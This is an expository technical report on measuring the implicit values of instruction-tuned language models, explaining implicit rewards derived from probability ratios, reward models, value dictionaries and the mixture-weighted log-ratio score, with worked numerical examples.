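# Implicit values of instruction-tuned language models, measured by token-level reward comparisons

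## Language models, tuning and reward models

When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, language models from Meta's Llama family lean towards "Freedom" and models from Google's Gemma family lean towards "Love". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports this split both in the probabilities that the language models give to each word and in reward models, which developers build from language models to score answers in place of human judges. Comparisons like this are a way to measure a model's implicit values, meaning the answers it favours whether or not anyone intended it to. One common method takes the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the same answer and treats it as an implicit reward, a score for how much more one model favours that answer than the other does.

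### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol that the model handles as one unit, and the list of all a model's tokens is its vocabulary. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000, according to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). These vocabularies include whole English words, fragments of words, pieces of other languages and scripts, computer code, emoji and blank space. Capitalization and spaces can distinguish one token from another, so "Love" and "LOVE" are separate tokens, as are "love" with and without a space in front of it.

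Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To produce a response, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

Multiplying many small probabilities gives numbers too small to work with easily, so researchers usually use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, 0.01 has one of about −4.6, and one in a million has one of about −13.8. Adding the log-probabilities of the tokens gives the log-probability of the whole response. Subtracting one model's log-probability from another's gives the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For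 example, if one model assigns "Freedom" a probability of 0.4 and another assigns it 0.1, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

### How a model becomes an assistant

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting pretrained model does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a large pretrained Llama model and the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, a model that had been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the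 dates of his two terms and stops.

The next stage is supervised instruction tuning. The training rule is still to make the next token more probable, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses. Developers normally apply the rule only to the response tokens, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. Special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which developers indicate in the name with "Instruct" for Llama and "IT" for Gemma.

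In training on human preferences, annotators compare two whole responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first fits a reward model to these choices. The language model then generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Many recent models are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Released models labelled "instruction-tuned" have often had some or all of this further training, and this report uses the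 label in that loose sense.

The training stages use very different amounts of computation. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million hours to pretrain its base model. The share of computation used for later training has grown since then. These figures don't establish which stage matters more for values. Lambert also points out that a few thousand examples of instruction tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially.

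### Reward models

An explicit reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, higher for responses that people would be expected to prefer. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

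Lambert's *Lecture 2*, a set of slides that accompanies the book, gives an example pair of responses to a prompt asking for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the rejected response attributes the color to how light interacts "with the atmosphere and stuff". If a reward model gave the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5 (invented scores), the formula would convert the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), about 0.82, that the judge prefers the chosen response.

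Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. Here that probability is about 0.82, so the penalty is about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the penalty about 1.70. Pairs on which the model disagrees with the annotator therefore change its parameters most.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same result as 2.0 and 0.5. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 4 from one reward model cannot be compared with a score of 4 from another. The order of scores within a single model is still informative. Christian and colleagues (2025) used a small reward model built on Gemma to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-token answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, a procedure called exhaustive token search.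 "LOVE" received 4.56, "wonder" 4.09, and "ransomware" −9.38.

Developers almost always build a reward model from an existing language model, usually one that is already instruction-tuned. They add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number. This layer needs only one weight for each dimension of the internal state. All other parameters are copied from the language model and then adjusted by training on preferences, often in a single pass through the data. People in the field call the original language model the base model. The term is ambiguous because many writers also use it for a pretrained model, whereas the base model of a reward model has typically had instruction tuning as well.

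A reward model can inherit values from a language model because it starts as a copy of that model. Annotators compare explanations, recipes and pieces of code, but presumably rarely compare "Freedom" with "Love" as one-word answers. The Bradley-Terry penalty constrains the scores of the responses that appear in the data. The score of a response unlike any of them depends on how the model generalises, and so on which texts have similar internal representations. Much of that structure exists before preference training begins. Two developers could therefore train copies of two different language models on identical preference data and get reward models that agree on the training pairs but disagree elsewhere. How much they disagree has to be measured by experiment.

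### Agency, communion and the moral foundations

To infer values from single words, researchers have borrowed word lists from psychology. The two values that matter most here are agency and communion, terms the psychologist David Bakan introduced in 1966. He used agency for an organism's existence as an individual and communion for its participation in something larger. Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, describe agentic qualities as those that help a person reach goals, such as being ambitious or capable, and communal qualities as those that help a person form and keep relationships, such as being friendly or fair. The two dimensions fitted the answers of the 1,808 people they tested in all six countries: Germany, France, Australia, Poland, China and the United States.

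Agency and communion are separate dimensions, so a person can be high on both. A model can be too. It may rank "freedom" and "love" far above nearly everything else in its vocabulary and still differ from another model in which of the two it ranks first.

Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019), in *The big two dictionaries*, compiled a list of words for each dimension, agency and communion. They checked the lists against older word categories on related themes and against people's ratings, then applied them to job advertisements. Advertisements for male-dominated jobs used more agentic than communal words, and those for female-dominated jobs did the reverse. Many entries are stems with a wildcard, so that "achiev\*" covers "achieve" and "achievement". Stems are a problem when applied to a model's entire vocabulary, because "win\*" also matches "winter" and "wing". Christian and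 colleagues (2026) therefore wrote out the plausible completions by hand, which gave 963 words, 162 of which they count as nouns.

The other scheme is moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into five kinds. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) calls them harm/care, fairness/reciprocity, ingroup/loyalty, authority/respect and purity/sanctity. Psychologists compiled a dictionary for the five by hand and used it to compare the sermons of liberal and conservative preachers. A larger second version, MFD2, comes from *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?* (Frimer, 2019). It lists "virtue" words, for upholding a foundation, and "vice" words, for violating it. The 2026 study of reward models used only the virtue words.

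Frimer's results are a reason to be careful with such lists. He repeated the sermon study twice and extended it to politics, the media and organisations. On average, 30% of the replications succeeded, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the original. Conservatives used slightly more purity words than liberals, with a correlation of 0.14, but slightly fewer loyalty words, contrary to the theory's prediction. The problem may be the theory about liberals and conservatives rather than the dictionary. Either way, counting moral words was a weak guide to people's politics, so we can't assume it is a strong guide to anything comparable in a model.

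### From word scores to a value profile

The researcher asks the model a question, scores each word in the dictionary as a possible answer, and sorts the words from highest to lowest score. Each word's score is its reward if the model is a reward model, or its log-probability if it is a language model. The agency score is the median rank of the agency words, and the communion score is calculated the same way. Ranks allow comparison between models whose rewards have no common zero, and the median limits the effect of any one extreme word. An invented example with six words shows the arithmetic.

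| Word | Dictionary | Rank in model A | Rank in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| freedom | agency | 1 | 3 |
| love | communion | 2 | 1 |
| success | agency | 3 | 5 |
| family | communion | 4 | 2 |
| skill | agency | 5 | 6 |
| friends | communion | 6 | 4 |

In model A the median rank is 3 for agency and 4 for communion. In model B it is 5 for agency and 2 for communion. Model A leans towards agency compared with model B, even though its second-ranked word is "love". The real results are also relative. The Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues examined still had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but fewer communion words than the Gemma-based ones.

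A word could also rank high for reasons unrelated to values, such as being common in the training text. Researchers guard against this by varying the wording of the question and by asking for the worst thing ever as well as the greatest. A model that favours a word only because it is common should rank it high for both questions.

In psychology, Abele and colleagues describe values as mental representations of broad goals that matter to people and guide what they perceive, judge and do. Here, a value is only a measured tendency to favour some words or answers over others, with no claim that the model holds a conviction or would act on one. A model's value profile is the pattern of values it ranks higher or lower under a stated measure. The definition includes the measure because a model could show one profile in one-word answers and a different one in a questionnaire or a page of advice.

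Researchers can read a result like the Freedom/Love split in three ways. Christian and colleagues argue that model families acquire different values in pretraining, and that the reward models built on them inherit those differences. On another view, instruction tuning and preference training set a model's values, so a family's profile mostly reflects the data its developer chose for those stages. A more sceptical view is that one-word scores measure values poorly, wherever the differences come from. One piece of evidence for this view is the 2025 finding by Christian and colleagues that tuned language models, when asked for the greatest thing ever, tended to give high probability to openers such as "The" and "A".

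## How two models' probabilities define a reward

A ratio of two models' probabilities can be read as a reward because of a formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The formula relates the reward used in tuning to the model's probabilities before and after tuning, so anyone who has both models can work backward from their probabilities to a reward.

### From a reward to a tuned model

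Let the reference model be the model before tuning, and let ref(y | x) be the probability that it gives to response y after prompt x. Let tuned(y | x) be the same probability after tuning, and r(x, y) the reward for the response. If the reward were all that counted, the best model would always give the single highest-scoring response. Developers don't want that, partly because a reward model is unreliable on text far from its training data, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. An early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used the score

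r(x, y) − β × ln(tuned(y | x) / ref(y | x)).

The positive number β sets how large the penalty is for departing from the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the tuned model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when the models are identical and positive otherwise.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how to find the probabilities that make the average score as high as possible. Dividing the score by −β turns the task into making the average of

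ln(tuned(y | x) / ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β

as low as possible. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this equals the average of ln(tuned / (ref × exp(r/β))). The products ref × exp(r/β) do not generally add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z(x), turns them into probabilities. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between the tuned model and these rescaled probabilities, minus ln Z(x). Nothing about the tuned model affects Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the tuned model matches the rescaled probabilities exactly:

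tuned(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In an invented example with β = 1, the reference model answers the "greatest thing ever" question with "Love" 50% of the time and "Freedom" 30% of the time. The reward is ln 2, about 0.693, for "Freedom" and zero for every other answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
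| Love | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.385 | −0.262 |
| Freedom | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.6 | 0.462 | 0.431 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.154 | −0.262 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.3, and dividing each entry by Z gives the tuned probabilities. The tuned model's average score is 0.262. The unchanged reference model would score 0.208, and a model that always answered "Freedom" would score −0.511, because the penalty would outweigh the reward.

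### From a tuned model back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × ln(tuned(y | x) / ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt. The two models are enough to compute the first term but not the second, because Z(x) depends on the unknown reward.

In the example, the log-ratios are 0.431 for "Freedom" and −0.262 for "Love". Their difference, 0.693, equals the difference between the true rewards, but each log-ratio is lower than the true reward by ln 1.3, or 0.262. The log-ratio for "Love" is negative only because "Freedom" gained probability and the probabilities must add up to 1, not because the training penalised that word.

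Rafailov and colleagues wanted the inverted formula for training, not for measurement. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels when the implicit reward replaces r:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B))).

In the example, this gives a probability of two thirds that a judge prefers "Freedom" to "Love". Direct preference optimisation fits this formula to annotators' choices, and each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 preferred their model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained by conventional reinforcement learning. They also proved that any reward can be written as β times a log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt.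 That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the log-ratio form loses no generality.

The missing prompt term has a visible effect during training. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses can never be above zero (it is −0.054 in the example), and it falls as the models diverge. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that developers often first train the reference model on the chosen responses, so the implicit reward of those responses should fall during preference training. In their experiment, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell while the gap between them widened, and only this gap carries information about the preference.

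Papers differ in where they put β. This report divides the reward by β in the exponent, as Rafailov and colleagues and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) do. Christian and colleagues (2026) multiply the penalty by 1/β, so the log-ratio in their inverted formula should also be multiplied by 1/β, but they multiply it by β. The slip doesn't change how the tokens rank, because it only multiplies every score by the same positive number.

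### From whole responses to tokens

The derivation applies to complete responses, whereas exhaustive token search scores single tokens. Because log-probabilities add, a response's log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, but this does not necessarily mean that each term is the reward for that token.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) worked out what each term means when the tuned model is the best one for its reward:

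β × ln(tuned(token) / ref(token)) = reward for the token + V(after) − V(before).

Both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. V is the value of the reward still to come, a kind of average over the reference model's continuations that gives extra weight to the high-reward ones. A token can therefore score well because it is rewarded itself or because it makes a later reward more likely. In conventional training the reward model scores only the finished response, so no token before the last has its own reward.

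In a variant of the example, suppose the reference model opens with "The" 60% of the time and continues with "freedom" half of those times, so the response "The freedom" has probability 0.3. Only this response earns the reward of 0.693. Before the first token, V is ln 1.3, or 0.262. After "The", it is ln(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.405, and after the complete response it is zero. The term for "The" is 0.405 − 0.262 = 0.143, which is positive even though "The" earns no reward by itself. The term for "freedom" is 0.693 − 0.405 = 0.288. The two terms add up to 0.431, the same log-ratio as in the table.

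In a one-word comparison, the probability of "Freedom" as the next token is the total probability of all responses that begin with that token, including "Freedom of speech" and a paragraph on the history of liberty. The token's log-ratio therefore compares the two models on all of those responses together. It equals the log-ratio of the one-word answer only if both models are equally likely to end the response after that token.

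Token terms can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The token scores of a model trained by direct preference optimisation changed mainly in the two altered passages. The example was hand-picked, though, and the model was small, at 2.8 billion parameters.

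The token terms would follow if training settled the probability of every possible response, but real training data covers very few responses and constrains only their totals. Gao, Chen and colleagues (*Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, 2026) note that many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit the training signal equally well, so a token's score may reflect formatting or something else that happens to correlate with success. They also cite evidence that implicit rewards can generalise worse than explicit ones. They trained a small Qwen model to judge every partial response instead of only the finished one. Its average score at locating errors in step-by-step reasoning was 39.1, compared with 27.8 and 25.4 for two implicit reward models trained on whole responses. The log-ratio has the same form in all three models, so the improvement comes from what the training constrained.

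### Related and unrelated models

Researchers apply the inverted formula to two kinds of model pairs. In the first kind, one model was trained from the other, as Gemma's instruction-tuned version was from its pretrained version, and the log-ratio shows what tuning favoured. If the developer used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and training came close to the best solution, the implicit reward approximates the reward used in training. But most released models have been through several training stages, and log-ratios add up across stages. The log-ratio between the final and pretrained models therefore combines any preference for freedom with everything else the model learned after pretraining, such as answering a question instead of continuing it.

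In the second kind of pair, neither model descends from the other, but we can still define a reward. For any two models A and B, let the reward r be β × ln(B/A), provided that A gives some probability to every response B can produce. Multiplying A's probabilities by exp(r/β) then gives exactly B's probabilities, with Z equal to 1, so B is the best possible result of tuning A on that reward. Christian and colleagues (2026) use this to ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody trained Llama that way, and the reward simply restates the difference between the two models. Swapping the models reverses its sign.

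That difference includes anything that makes the two models' probabilities diverge, whether a value, a habit of opening with bold type or a preference for one synonym over another. Llama and Gemma also have different vocabularies. The condition fails for tokens that only one of them has, so a comparison can use only the tokens they share. Rescaling each model's probabilities over the shared tokens adds the same constant to every log-ratio for a prompt, so the gaps between tokens' log-ratios stay the same.

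The two kinds of comparison are related because log-ratios add. The gap in log-probability between two tuned models equals the gap between their pretrained versions plus the difference in how much tuning changed each. The following probabilities are invented.

| Model | Love | Freedom | ln(Freedom / Love) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, pretrained | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Family A, tuned | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
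| Family B, pretrained | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Family B, tuned | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The tuned models differ by 0.69 + 1.79 = 2.48 in how strongly they favour "Freedom" over "Love". A gap of 0.69 existed before tuning. Tuning then moved family B towards "Freedom" by 0.69 and family A towards "Love" by 1.10. The calculation does not show what caused the gap. Tuning might have amplified a leaning from pretraining, or the two developers might have used different data. Separating these explanations requires giving both pretrained models the same tuning.

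### What the probabilities cannot recover

Because the implicit reward leaves out the prompt term, "Freedom" can have an implicit reward of 0.4 under two different questions even if its actual rewards differ. The prompt term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's under the same question, so the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" can be compared across questions, provided β is the same.

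The scale β is also unknown. A reward gap of 0.693 with β = 1 produces the same tuned model as a gap of 0.0693 with β = 0.1. A large log-ratio can therefore come from a strong reward or a weak penalty, and we can't tell which from the two models alone. For unrelated models there was no penalty, so β is arbitrary and only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

Different kinds of training can also produce the same probabilities. In the first example, a reward of ln 2 raised the probability of "Freedom" from 0.3 to 0.462. Supervised training, with no reward, could produce the same tuned model if 46.2% of the training answers were "Freedom", 38.5% "Love" and 15.4% something else. The implicit reward would be identical, because it describes the tuned model as if someone had optimised it for that reward, whether or not anyone did.

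The ambiguity is wider at the level of tokens. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour determines a reward only up to a potential, a result it traces to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 econometric work on inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices. A potential is a number attached to each state, and a language model's state is the text so far. Adding the potential of the text after a token and subtracting that of the text before it changes the token's reward but not the best model. The terms V(after) − V(before) have this form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined for actions that never occur. A language model gives every token some probability, so strictly this applies to no token, but a researcher who works from samples will never see most tokens. A researcher who reads the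 probabilities directly will find that tokens neither model would realistically output can have very large log-ratios. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the models' average probability, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR).

### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour maximises it. The log-ratio is an unusually easy case because the researcher can read the probabilities from both models. Other methods need only samples of text, so they work even on models whose developers do not release the probabilities.

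Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, measured how many rewards fit the same behaviour. They collected pairs of continuations, one from a language model and one from a version of it tuned to be less toxic. They treated the tuned model's continuation as preferred and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features. They then estimated a probability distribution over all sets of weights, rather than a single best set. The wider the distribution, the more uncertain the reward remains.

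For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the reward was fitted either in a single round or in five successive rounds, each starting from the result of the last. The inferred reward ranked the tuned model's continuation higher in 76.0% of pairs after the single round and 75.2% after the five. The log-determinant, which measures the spread of the inferred reward, was −196 for the single round and −897 for the five, where lower means narrower. Rewards that predict behaviour almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how tightly the evidence constrains them.

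Bou and colleagues used the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the reward from the first of the five rounds, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, its text stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. Even a narrow spread does not guarantee that the inferred reward is correct, because the spread covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features, and a reward of another form could fit the same pairs.

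In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a reward using a separate network. For each prompt, they give the network one response from the tuned model and four from its baseline, and train it to pick out the tuned model's response. Under the formula for the tuned model, Z(x) and the baseline's probabilities cancel in this task, so the network can learn the reward without them. Beigi and colleagues prove that this reward is unique up to a constant for each prompt, the same limit as for the log-ratio.

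Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models tuned with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, as judged by GPT-4, where 50% would mean parity. Beigi and colleagues also broke the reconstructed reward into features. In a setting where tuning was known to encourage long answers, they found 22 features that inflated the score, including stylistic ones such as restatement and needless caveats.

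These results are good evidence that contrasting two models can recover a reward, but they all come from comparing a tuned model with its own baseline, where the true reward was known. Christian and colleagues say they know of no earlier systematic analysis of the reward defined by two existing language models. Gemma and Llama have no true reward to check against, so the closest substitute is to change one model in a known way and see whether a log-ratio score detects the change.

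## Turning probability ratios into a usable score

### Why the raw ratio fails

Most tokens in a model's vocabulary could never sensibly answer a given question, and their tiny probabilities often differ between models by large factors for no interesting reason. Suppose models P and Q answer the "greatest thing ever" question, and one of these junk tokens is a scrap of computer code.

| Token | Probability in P | Probability in Q | Log-ratio, ln(Q/P) |
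|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| Junk | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 |

The log-ratio ranks a junk token first, even though Q would produce that token only about once in a billion times it was asked the question.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that generates text by choosing tokens that are more probable under a large model than under a small one. In a passage where sensible next tokens included "Hawaii" and "1961", "NetMessage" had the highest log-ratio, 10.6, although its probability was only 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in a hundred trillion under the small one.

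Li and colleagues solved this by considering only tokens whose probability in the large model is at least a tenth of the most probable token's. *LoopCD* (2026) applies the same cut-off to a model that passes its text through the same layers several times, and compares the last pass with an earlier one.

A cut-off works less well for comparing values because the result depends on which model's probabilities set the threshold. In the example, Q's probabilities give a threshold of 0.05, which removes junk and keeps both words. P's probabilities give a threshold of 0.06, which also removes "Freedom", the word on which the two models differ most. This asymmetry is harmless when only one model's text matters, but a comparison of two models should treat them alike.

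### Weighting by the average probability

Christian and colleagues (2026) keep every token and weight its log-ratio by the average of its two probabilities. If p is a token's probability in model P and q its probability in model Q, then

MWLR = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

"Freedom" has an average probability of 0.275, so its score is 0.275 × 2.303 = 0.633. "Love" has an average probability of 0.40, so its score is 0.40 × (−1.099) = −0.439. The junk token scores about 0.000000003. A score is positive if Q gives the token a higher probability than P does, and negative if Q gives it a lower one. A token can score far from zero only if at least one of the models would plausibly output it. With a small Gemma model as P and a small Llama model as Q, "Freedom" ranks first and "Love" ranks second to last.

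For moderate ratios, MWLR is close to the plain difference q − p. For "Love", the difference is −0.40 and the score is −0.439. For "Freedom", the difference is 0.45 and the score is 0.633. The score is always at least as far from zero as the difference, and the gap widens as the ratio grows.

The weighting therefore favours common tokens. If one word's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.02, the first change scores −0.100 and the second only 0.031, even though the second word became twenty times as likely. This suits someone who wants to know what users will notice, but someone looking for early signs of a new tendency might care more about the rare word.

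MWLR also loses the property that made the log-ratio a reward, which is that tuning P on the raw log-ratio with β = 1 reproduces Q exactly. Tuning P on MWLR with the same β, and treating all the remaining answers as one, gives "Freedom" a probability of about 0.12 instead of 0.50. Changing β doesn't fix this, because the weighting compresses some gaps between tokens more than others. Strictly, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is the raw log-ratio, including its junk values, although Christian and colleagues present MWLR as an answer to that question. MWLR picks out the parts of that reward that make a visible difference.

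### Eight candidate scores

MWLR was one of eight scores that Christian and colleagues considered. The table gives the value of each for "Love" and "Freedom" in the example. Junk scores 6.91 on the raw log-ratio and zero or almost zero on all the others.

| Score | Formula | Love | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | ln q − ln p | −1.10 | 2.30 |
| Log-ratio with a floor at −20 | the same, counting any log-probability below −20 as −20 | −1.10 | 2.30 |
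| Log-ratio with a floor at −10 | the same, with −10 | −1.10 | 2.30 |
| P-weighted | p × (ln q − ln p) | −0.66 | 0.12 |
| Q-weighted | q × (ln q − ln p) | −0.22 | 1.15 |
| MWLR | ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p) | −0.44 | 0.63 |
| Geometric-mean-weighted | √(pq) × (ln q − ln p) | −0.38 | 0.36 |
| Jensen-Shannon log-ratio | ½(q ln(q/m) − p ln(p/m)), where m = ½(p + q) | −0.19 | 0.19 |

A log-probability of −20 corresponds to a probability of about 2 in a billion, and −10 to about 1 in 22,000. The floors stop differences below those levels from counting, but tokens just above them can still score too high. If a token has a probability of 0.001 in Q and one in a trillion in P, the version with a floor at −10 gives it 3.09, ahead of "Freedom", while MWLR gives it 0.010.

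The P-weighted and Q-weighted scores come from the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Summing the Q-weighted scores over all tokens gives the divergence of Q from P, and summing the P-weighted scores gives the negative of the divergence of P from Q. A token's MWLR is the average of its two scores.

Unlike MWLR, neither of them is antisymmetric. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of an antisymmetric score, which reverses the ranking of tokens. For example, MWLR gives "Freedom" a score of 0.633 from P to Q and −0.633 from Q to P. The P-weighted score always uses the probability from the starting model, so swapping the models also changes the weights. Its largest value in magnitude is −0.66 for "Love" from P to Q, but −1.15 for "Freedom" from Q to P. The word that separates the models most therefore depends on which model comes first. Christian and colleagues wanted one line running from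 Gemma to Llama, with the tokens most typical of each model at opposite ends, and only an antisymmetric score gives that.

The Jensen-Shannon log-ratio adapts the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) used to compare word frequencies across two centuries of books. The Kullback-Leibler divergence would have posed a similar difficulty there, because it becomes infinite if a word appears in one year and not in the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each year with the average of the two, so it never divides by zero. Measured in bits, a single word can contribute at most its average probability. A slight change in the frequency of a word as common as "the" can still make a large contribution.

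That divergence adds the two halves of its formula, as the list of per-word terms in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) also shows, and the result is never negative. It measures how much a word separates two texts but not which text uses the word more. Pechenick and colleagues showed the direction separately, by drawing a word's bar to the left or the right. Christian and colleagues subtract one half from the other, so the sign shows the direction, but the number is somewhat different. For "Freedom", the sum is 0.107 and the difference is 0.192.

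### The authority-word test

To choose among the eight scores, Christian and colleagues changed a model in a known way and checked which scores reflected the change. They took ten words from the authority list of the moral foundations dictionary: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They paired each word with 36 questions of the "greatest thing ever" kind, making 360 prompt-response pairs. They then trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on these pairs for 50 passes, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

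The tuned model answered each of nine held-back questions with one of the ten words. For each question, the researchers scored tokens by comparing the tuned model with the original, then counted how many of the ten words were among the ten highest-scoring tokens. All ten words appeared in the top ten under four scores: the log-ratio with a floor at −10, the Q-weighted score, MWLR and the Jensen-Shannon log-ratio.

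That result held only when the test prompts had the same chat template (the special tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns) as the training prompts. Otherwise, MWLR and the Q-weighted score did equally well, and Christian and colleagues preferred MWLR because it is antisymmetric. They write in their main text that MWLR outperformed all the other measures, but their appendix supports only the weaker claim that no other score did better in both conditions.

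The scores that fell short probably did so for two reasons. The raw log-ratio and the version with a floor at −20 can be high for unlikely tokens that happened to rise by a large factor. The P-weighted and geometric-mean-weighted scores are close to zero whenever the original model gave a token almost no probability, as with a newly planted word. Suppose the probability of "hierarchy" rises from one in a hundred million to 0.1. Its geometric-mean-weighted score is 0.0005, lower than the 0.0007 of a token that went from 0.0001 to 0.001. MWLR gives "hierarchy" 0.81 and the other token 0.001.

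Christian and colleagues also averaged MWLR over each of the dictionary's ten lists of virtue and vice words. Only the authority virtues had an average different from zero, which suggests that the score doesn't respond to moral words in general. But that average includes the ten trained words, so it can't show whether the tuning made the model favour authority more broadly or only those ten words.

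The test is easy in other ways too. The model was trained for fifty passes through 360 pairs, enough to make the change obvious from its answers without any score. The researchers planted single words and then looked for single words, using questions almost identical to the ones in training. The two models differed in nothing else, so little else could be mistaken for the planted change, unlike in a comparison of Gemma with Llama. A harder test would train a model lightly, or plant a value through longer texts that never give a one-word answer. It would also need a control model, retrained only in style, to check whether MWLR shows a change in values where there was none.

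### No upper limit and no common scale

MWLR suppresses tokens that neither model would output. It does much less about tokens that only one of them would output. Keep the probability of "Freedom" in Q at 0.5 and let its probability in P shrink:

| Probability in P | MWLR | Jensen-Shannon log-ratio | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.192 | 0.450 |
| 0.001 | 1.56 | 0.176 | 0.499 |
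| 1 in a million | 3.28 | 0.173 | 0.500 |
| 1 in a trillion | 6.73 | 0.173 | 0.500 |

As P's probability approaches zero, MWLR grows without limit, rising by about 1.73 with each further thousandfold drop. The score doubles when P's probability for an answer falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, a difference nobody could detect by talking to P. A high MWLR can therefore come from one model giving a word almost no probability, as well as from the other model giving it a high probability.

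The Jensen-Shannon log-ratio is at most about 0.39 times the larger probability. It peaks when P's probability is around 0.04, then falls slightly as the models move further apart. The plain difference never exceeds 1 and has no such dip, but it does not use the log-ratio from which the reward interpretation comes.

MWLR is also not additive. Suppose three models give "Freedom" probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The step from 0.05 to 0.2 scores 0.173 and the step from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.321, for a total of 0.494, but comparing 0.05 with 0.5 directly gives 0.633. With raw log-ratios, the two steps are 1.386 and 0.916, which add up to the direct comparison's 2.303, apart from rounding.

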